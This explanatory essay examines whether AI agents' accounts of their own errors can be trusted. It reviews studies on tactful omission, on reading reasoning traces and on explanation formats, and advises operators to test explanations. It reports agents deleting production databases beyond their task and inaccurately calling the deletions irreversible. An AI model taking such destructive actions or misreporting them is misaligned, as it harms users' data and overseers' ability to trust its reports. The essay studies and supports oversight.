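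That admission is less exact than it sounds. The one system rule the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history. Deleting a storage volume is arguably worse, as the agent pointed out, but it is not a git command. Anyone who uses the confession to count broken rules is relying on the agent's interpretation of those rules.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds two causes. The token gave access to the whole account because the setup process did not make clear which kind to choose. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. Neither cause appears in the confession as Crane quotes it. The agent had also called the deletion irreversible, but the backups had only looked unavailable,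 and Railway recovered the data.

Crane looked beyond the confession and, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes, put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. He and Railway both had reasons to shift blame, and they disagree about whether customers could have limited a token's permissions. But they agree that the token could do far more than its task required, and that nothing delayed the deletion.

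Neither replacing the agent nor trusting it to have learned from its mistake would have fixed either weakness. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, which protects customers regardless of what an agent has learned.

A perceptive account of an error is not good evidence of sound judgment in general. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the models to explain their choices. One model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Yet when the models saw the answers without context, this model was the least accurate and the most confident of the six. It was right 23% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and its average confidence was 88%. The study shows that a model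 can describe a bias well and still be badly affected by it, but with only three texts it cannot show how common this is.

### What a tactful speaker leaves out

The confession Crane quotes also does not mention anything PocketOS had done, such as leaving a powerful token in a file. The agent may not have recognised this as a cause, or it may have been responding to blame. It may also have been tactful, as people are when they leave out causes that would make a listener feel bad.

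*Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 100 people who played a doctor. A patient asks why they have a disease. The cause may be a virus, heavy drinking in youth, or both. Some patients are at ease with their past choices, while others often wonder whether drinking was their greatest mistake. The doctor knows the test results and chooses which facts to mention. The patient has only days to live, so the answer cannot affect any future decision.

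Afterwards, 49% of participants said they had taken the patient's temperament into account. Collins and colleagues call this group tactful and the rest candid. Tactful participants gave both facts 56.6% of the time, and candid ones 84.3%. When an insecure patient had both the virus and a history of excessive drinking, tactful participants tended to mention only the virus.

The researchers modelled the value of an explanation $u$ as

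$$V(u) = \alpha_E\,E(u) + \alpha_F\,F(u) - \alpha_R\,R(u).$$

$E(u)$ is how well the explanation makes sense of the illness. $F(u)$ is the probability the patient ends up assigning to the true facts, so it falls if an omission leads the patient to a false conclusion. $R(u)$ is the penalty for the patient's regret, which depends on how likely the patient thinks the illness would have been without the drinking. The $\alpha$ terms are weights the researchers estimated from participants' choices.

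| Weight | Tactful participants | Candid participants |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, insecure patient | 15.12 | 0.01 |
| Regret, confident patient | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Avoiding false conclusions | 2.75 | 6.66 |

Tactful participants therefore cared about false conclusions, but less than candid ones did. The model explained 84% of the variation in tactful participants' choices with the regret term and 58% without it. In a repeat of the experiment with 120 people and milk instead of alcohol, the figures were 76% and 70%, and the weight on regret was no longer clearly above zero. Tact seems to matter most when the omitted cause is something people feel guilty about.

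A tactful speaker's silence is therefore stronger evidence on some subjects than on others. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator's vague instruction helped cause the lost orders, and that a tactful agent would mention this only 30% of the time if it were true. By the earlier formula for silence, not hearing about the instruction lowers the probability only from 50% to about 41%. Silence about a faulty network could be much better evidence that the network was working, since blaming the network would offend nobody. If the agent does name the operator's instruction, the operator should take that seriously, because a tactful speaker would have preferred to leave it out.

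Tact can mislead people when they notice it. Collins and colleagues point out that a patient may notice a doctor avoiding mention of alcohol and conclude that drinking was to blame. The doctor may then need to say that drinking was not the cause, even if the patient had barely considered it. The experiment did not test what listeners infer, and it involved no AI systems. Models often validate users, which makes tactful omissions plausible, but agreeing with users is different from hiding their mistakes.

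### Whether to ask an agent about its mistakes

After the Replit incident, the software engineer Goedecke argued in *Do not yell at the language model* that questioning an agent about its errors is itself an error. A model produces text that fits the conversation so far, including the character its earlier replies suggest. If a user makes it admit that it is careless or dishonest, the admission becomes part of the conversation, and its later replies may fit that description too. Goedecke recommends correcting the mistake briefly and moving on, starting a new conversation, or returning to the point just before the mistake. The mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much harm an apology does.

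Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots echo the language of apology but are probably not the kind of agents that can apologise. If so, an operator should not treat an agent's statement that it takes responsibility as a commitment to act differently.

The accounts themselves may explain very little. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* imagines an agent that crosses an authorisation boundary, which we explain by saying that it cared more about finishing the task. Had it stopped, we could have said that it understood the boundary and decided to respect it. Since we could have told a plausible story about either outcome, the plausibility of the one we tell afterwards is little reason to believe it. Agents can produce such stories about themselves as easily as observers can, which is more worrying because their self-knowledge is limited.

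These objections apply most strongly to demanding an apology or treating the agent's answer as testimony. An operator can instead use the answer as a source of hypotheses. If queries came back empty, as the Replit agent claimed, the log should show empty results shortly before the deletion. If the PocketOS agent never checked whether staging and production shared the volume, as it claimed, its log should contain no such check. Either claim could turn out to be false, and either could help an investigator find the right part of a very long record. "I panicked" is less useful as a hypothesis because it predicts nothing that a log could contradict.

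It makes sense to save the log before questioning the agent, and to ask what happened before asking why. "What did the last query return?" is less likely to prompt an apology than "Why did you destroy my database?", and the operator can check the answer in seconds.

Even a confirmed detail may not be the cause of the mistake. If the log shows that the PocketOS agent never checked the volume, the agent might still have deleted it if it had checked. An investigator can also test this using Goedecke's suggestion of returning to the point before the mistake. In an isolated copy with dummy data, the investigator can tell the agent that the volume belongs to production and see whether the agent still deletes it. Several runs with and without that information would be better than one, because the agent's choices may vary by chance.

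## How well people read AI explanations, and which formats help

An investigator who reruns an agent can compare its explanation with what it does, but most overseers only read the explanation or the reasoning trace and decide what to believe. Several experiments have measured how often these readers are right. Some tested whether readers can find the causes in a trace, notice what an explanation leaves open, or spot a wrong answer. Others asked readers to predict what a model would do if the case were changed, which is closest to what the operator in the migration example needs to know.

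### Finding the causes in a reasoning trace

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving 15 school maths problems. To find the real influences, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If $q$ is the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ are the sentences so far, then sentence $s_c$ influenced the next one when

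$$M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

Here $M$ gives the sentence the model writes next, and $\not\approx$ indicates that the two results differ in meaning. The researchers turned off random sampling, so only the deletion could change the result.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. In each, they had to pick the one sentence out of four that had influenced a later sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the later sentence would have begun without the influential one. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Technical training, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no measurable difference.

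Participants were also often wrong when they agreed with each other. On half of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Participants were right more often on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 result is worse than guessing, so something in those traces must have drawn readers towards the wrong sentences.

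One question shows what may have gone wrong. In it, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence says each sprint is 60 metres. An earlier sentence gives the same length and looks like the obvious source, but deleting it left the marked sentence unchanged, while deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed it.

The length also appears in the problem itself, so the model could still find it there after the deletion. A participant who picked the obvious sentence may have been right that the model used it and wrong only about what would happen without it. Even if the deletion changed the next sentence, the answer might stay the same, because the model could state the length a moment later. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people cannot predict the effect of changing a trace than that they misunderstand how the model reached its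 answer. However, an operator deciding what to fix does need to predict the effect of a change.

### Noticing what an explanation leaves open

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied explanations of two simple kinds of statistical model, logistic regression and decision trees. These models are transparent, so the researchers could be sure every explanation was true. They told 200 people in the United Kingdom about systems that predict the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index.

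Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false. The other statement went beyond that information, so its correct answer was always "cannot infer".

| Type of explanation | What it shows | Correct about what it states |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How the prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% |
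| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have led to a low-risk prediction | 53% |
| Model architecture | The model's equation or decision tree | 50% |

Participants were much worse at recognizing what they could not infer from the explanations. Their best score was 39%, with counterfactual explanations, while guessing among the three answers would give 33%. On average, they answered "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. People who understood more of what the explanations stated were no better at recognizing what they could not infer. With feature importance and model architecture explanations, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

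The decision surface was the easiest type to understand, but participants tended to conclude that the two measurements it showed were the most important, although the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. Xuan and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as the reason. Another possible reason comes from Grice's theory, since a helpful speaker who shows two factors out of seven would normally choose the two that matter most. The operator who hears only about the backup makes a similar assumption about how the agent chose its reason. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not vary what participants believed about how the measurements were chosen.

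Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead. Their data fit this pattern, but they compared only four types of explanation, which also differed in format and came with different statements for readers to judge. Making explanations harder to read on this evidence would be a mistake. Adding the caveat "this does not show which measurements matter most" would be a more direct remedy.

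### Catching wrong answers

Overseers often have to accept or reject an answer they cannot check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) simulated this with maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but rarely solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

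Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share can fall because people accept more right answers, so it helps to look at wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. The group that saw only answers wrongly accepted 27.1% of all answers ($0.573 \times 0.473 \approx 0.271$).

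| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | False trust | Wrongly accepted (share of all answers) | Rightly accepted (share of all answers) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 27.1% | 30.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 27.0% | 37.5% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 25.5% | 33.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 43.9% | 29.0% | 37.0% | 58.3% |
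| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 23.4% | 33.9% | 60.4% |

The last column comes from a separate table in the paper and differs from the others by up to about one percentage point.

Palod and colleagues' figures show the highest rate of false trust in the group that saw only the answer, which contradicts their claim that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 6.8 points and of wrong answers by 1.9 points. Traces raised acceptance only of right answers. Participants accepted about 54% of the wrong answers whether or not they saw a trace, so a fairer criticism of traces is that they did not help people reject wrong answers.

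Showing people arguments for and against an answer gave the best result. They accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues call this the only format that did both, but summaries had the same two effects to a smaller extent.

These differences are too small to rely on. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so the fall from 27.1% to 23.4% represents about seven answers. Each group saw only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Arguments on both sides are promising but need a larger trial.

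Participants' sense that they understood the AI was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though the argument came from a model that had not produced the answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

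The experiment tested whether people could judge an answer, not whether they understood what had caused it. An argument against skipping the migration might persuade the operator that the agent had made a bad decision, but the operator would not learn from it that a freeze had contributed to that decision.

### Ways of laying out the reasoning

Developers can also present the same reasoning in different formats. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 participants. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, and the researchers kept only problems it had solved correctly in every format. They then planted a single error in some of the texts and asked participants to find the error, if there was one.

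| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority choice among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

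Participants slightly preferred a plan followed by a solution, but they located far more errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They most often chose a series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation. That format helped them locate errors, but it had the highest rate of false alarms.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each participant checked each format for errors only once, and some of those texts contained an error. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% may be only two false alarms versus five. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to attribute to chance. However, planted factual errors from one set of problems appeared in only two of the six formats, so the formats were not tested in exactly the same way.

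Plain steps therefore seem a sensible default for an overseer who wants to check an argument. An overseer who finds an error in a trace may not have found what caused the model's answer, because the model may not have relied on the faulty step. The ratings also give developers a reason not to choose a format by asking users which they like. Similarly, Kalyvas and colleagues found that a prompt made self-explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

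### Explanations that address the reader's alternative

Another remedy is to build the explanation around the foil, the option the person would have chosen instead of the AI's. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people who had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, while the AI suggests pilates.

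An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for choosing pilates. A contrastive one compared pilates with the exercise the person would probably have chosen, explaining that resistance training may be better for building muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the person's choice using a separate model trained on other people's choices. For comparison, some participants saw a contrast with a random exercise, and others chose an exercise first and then saw why the AI's choice was better.

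Everyone completed five tasks alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then another five alone. The first five let the researchers adjust for differences in initial skill.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct during those tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% | 58% |
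| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 57% | 43% | 59% |

People who saw a contrast with the predicted choice learned more than those who saw ordinary explanations, but they followed wrong advice just as often. This may be partly due to the study's design. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in its explanation was wrong too, so participants read a comparison of two bad options. The navigation agent that compared its route only with slower ones misled people similarly.

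The experiment provides only weak evidence that the choice of foil matters, because the advantage of a predicted choice over a random one was small enough to be due to chance. Using the person's actual choice did no better than predicting it, and it left participants feeling less competent and less free to decide. The experiment also measured skill at choosing exercises, not understanding of the AI. A similar explanation might teach the operator when it is safe to run a migration, but the results do not show that it would correct a false belief about why the agent skipped a migration.

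In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi and colleagues built the foil into a method for examining text classifiers themselves. Given two possible labels, such as two occupations for the subject of a biography, the method isolated the part of the model's internal representation that helped it decide between them. The researchers could then see which words or concepts affected that choice. This works when the model chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can give countless different replies.

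*CELL your Model* (2024) adapts contrastive explanation to language models by searching for a change to the prompt that produces a contrasting response. In one example, a question about the worst part of the model's job triggered its safeguards, while a question about the most important part received an informative answer. Because the method runs the model on the changed prompt, it does not depend on the model's explanation of its own behavior.

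Such a search may find a different contrast from the one the reader has in mind. Buçinca and colleagues raise this objection to older methods, which usually use the alternative closest to the model's decision as the foil. An operator who wonders why the agent did not send a message will learn little from being told what change would have made it run the migration.

### Predicting what the model will do next

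The prediction tests by Hong and Roth and by Mayne and colleagues measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual form of the test. A reader predicts the model's answer once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers compare both predictions with the actual answer.

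This test measures the effect of what an explanation implies as well as what it states, so it can catch a problem that faithfulness tests often miss. If a true answer about the backup leads the operator to predict that a fresh backup will be enough, and a freeze then stops the agent, the explanation gets no credit. But the result depends on which changes the researchers choose, and they will miss the problem if they never change the backup while leaving the freeze in place.

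So far, people seem to benefit much less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that may be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The model judges in the same study improved by 15 to 32 percentage points on average. On the questions that people answered, a model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

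This is a reason to be cautious about Mayne and colleagues' more encouraging results for 18 models, because the predictors in that study were also models. An explanation that helps a model acting as overseer may do little more than make a person more confident.

Hong and Roth also asked participants to give reasons for their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that covered the new question. They helped less when the new question changed a condition they hadn't addressed, as the freeze would in the migration example. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to give up a correct prediction. For instance, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

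More recent work tests behaviour that researchers did not set up in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour, mostly in responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently led the model to misread the code.

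Karvonen and colleagues then had other models predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. Some of these models saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the original model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped researchers find hidden behaviours that other people had deliberately trained into models. The tools' output usually described the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the feature had caused the behaviour.

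Training gave better results. Models trained to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour became more accurate, including on types of prompts they had not seen in training. But when two small models were trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from privileged access to their own workings. When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because many of their confident claims about what would change the behaviour were wrong.

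Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model doesn't need these predictions, because they can make the edit and see what happens. Their complete investigations cost about one or two dollars each. An agent that works on databases would cost more to test, since someone has to provide a safe copy of its environment, but that may still cost far less than losing a day of orders.

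### Questions for the operator

Suppose the migration agent skipped the migration when the backup was old and a freeze was in effect. Either one alone would have stopped it, but the agent tells the operator only about the backup. The operator can ask three questions before acting on this answer, then check the agent's behaviour.

The operator should start by naming the foil: "Why did you skip the migration rather than run it on schedule?" To learn why the agent did not send a message, the operator should ask a separate question. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend stating the foil, and their finding that people and models often infer different foils supports the advice. This support is indirect, because neither they nor Buçinca and colleagues tested whether stating the foil leads to more accurate beliefs.

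Next, the operator can ask what else would have stopped the agent: "If the backup had been an hour old, would anything else have stopped you?" This tests the belief that nothing else mattered. The question has some experimental support, because asking for every rule behind a denial made most open models' explanations more complete, although those models were not explaining their own decisions. An answer of "nothing else" is still weak evidence, while "there was also a freeze" is more useful because the operator can check for one.

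The third question is how the agent knows: "Is that in the log or your instructions, or are you reconstructing it?" This is worth asking because, in experiments on conversation, people infer less from what a speaker leaves out when the speaker has seen only part of the evidence. None of the experiments described here tested whether the question makes a model's answer more accurate, and an agent could invent a source as easily as a reason. But the operator can look up any source the agent names. If the log shows that the agent read the freeze notice before it stopped, the freeze becomes a plausible cause to test.

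Finally, the operator should test the changed case in an isolated copy. Two tests can tell the possibilities apart if the agent behaves consistently and nothing else is stopping it, but a fresh backup alone would not settle the question.

| What would stop the agent | Fresh backup, freeze in place | Old backup, freeze lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Only an old backup | Runs | Skips |
| Only a freeze | Skips | Runs |
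| Either one alone | Skips | Skips |
| Only both together | Runs | Runs |

If the agent skips in both tests, the operator should also try a fresh backup with the freeze lifted. A third skip would mean that something else is stopping it.

This step has the strongest support, because Levy and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both relied on changing the input and rerunning the model to establish what had influenced it. The method is limited because the copy may differ from the real system in ways that affect the agent.

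One run of each test may not be enough. Suppose an agent skips 80% of the time regardless of the backup's age. If the operator runs it once with an old backup and once with a fresh one, the results will differ 32% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the backup's age mattered. With ten runs of each, the skip rates would differ by 50 percentage points or more only about 1% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues used that 50-point threshold to decide whether an edit had changed a behaviour.

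Before each test, the operator can ask the agent to predict the result. Over many incidents, the operator would learn how often the agent's predictions come true, which is better evidence about its explanations than an average for other models. The operator would need to start a new record after any change to the model or its instructions, since the agent might behave or explain itself differently.
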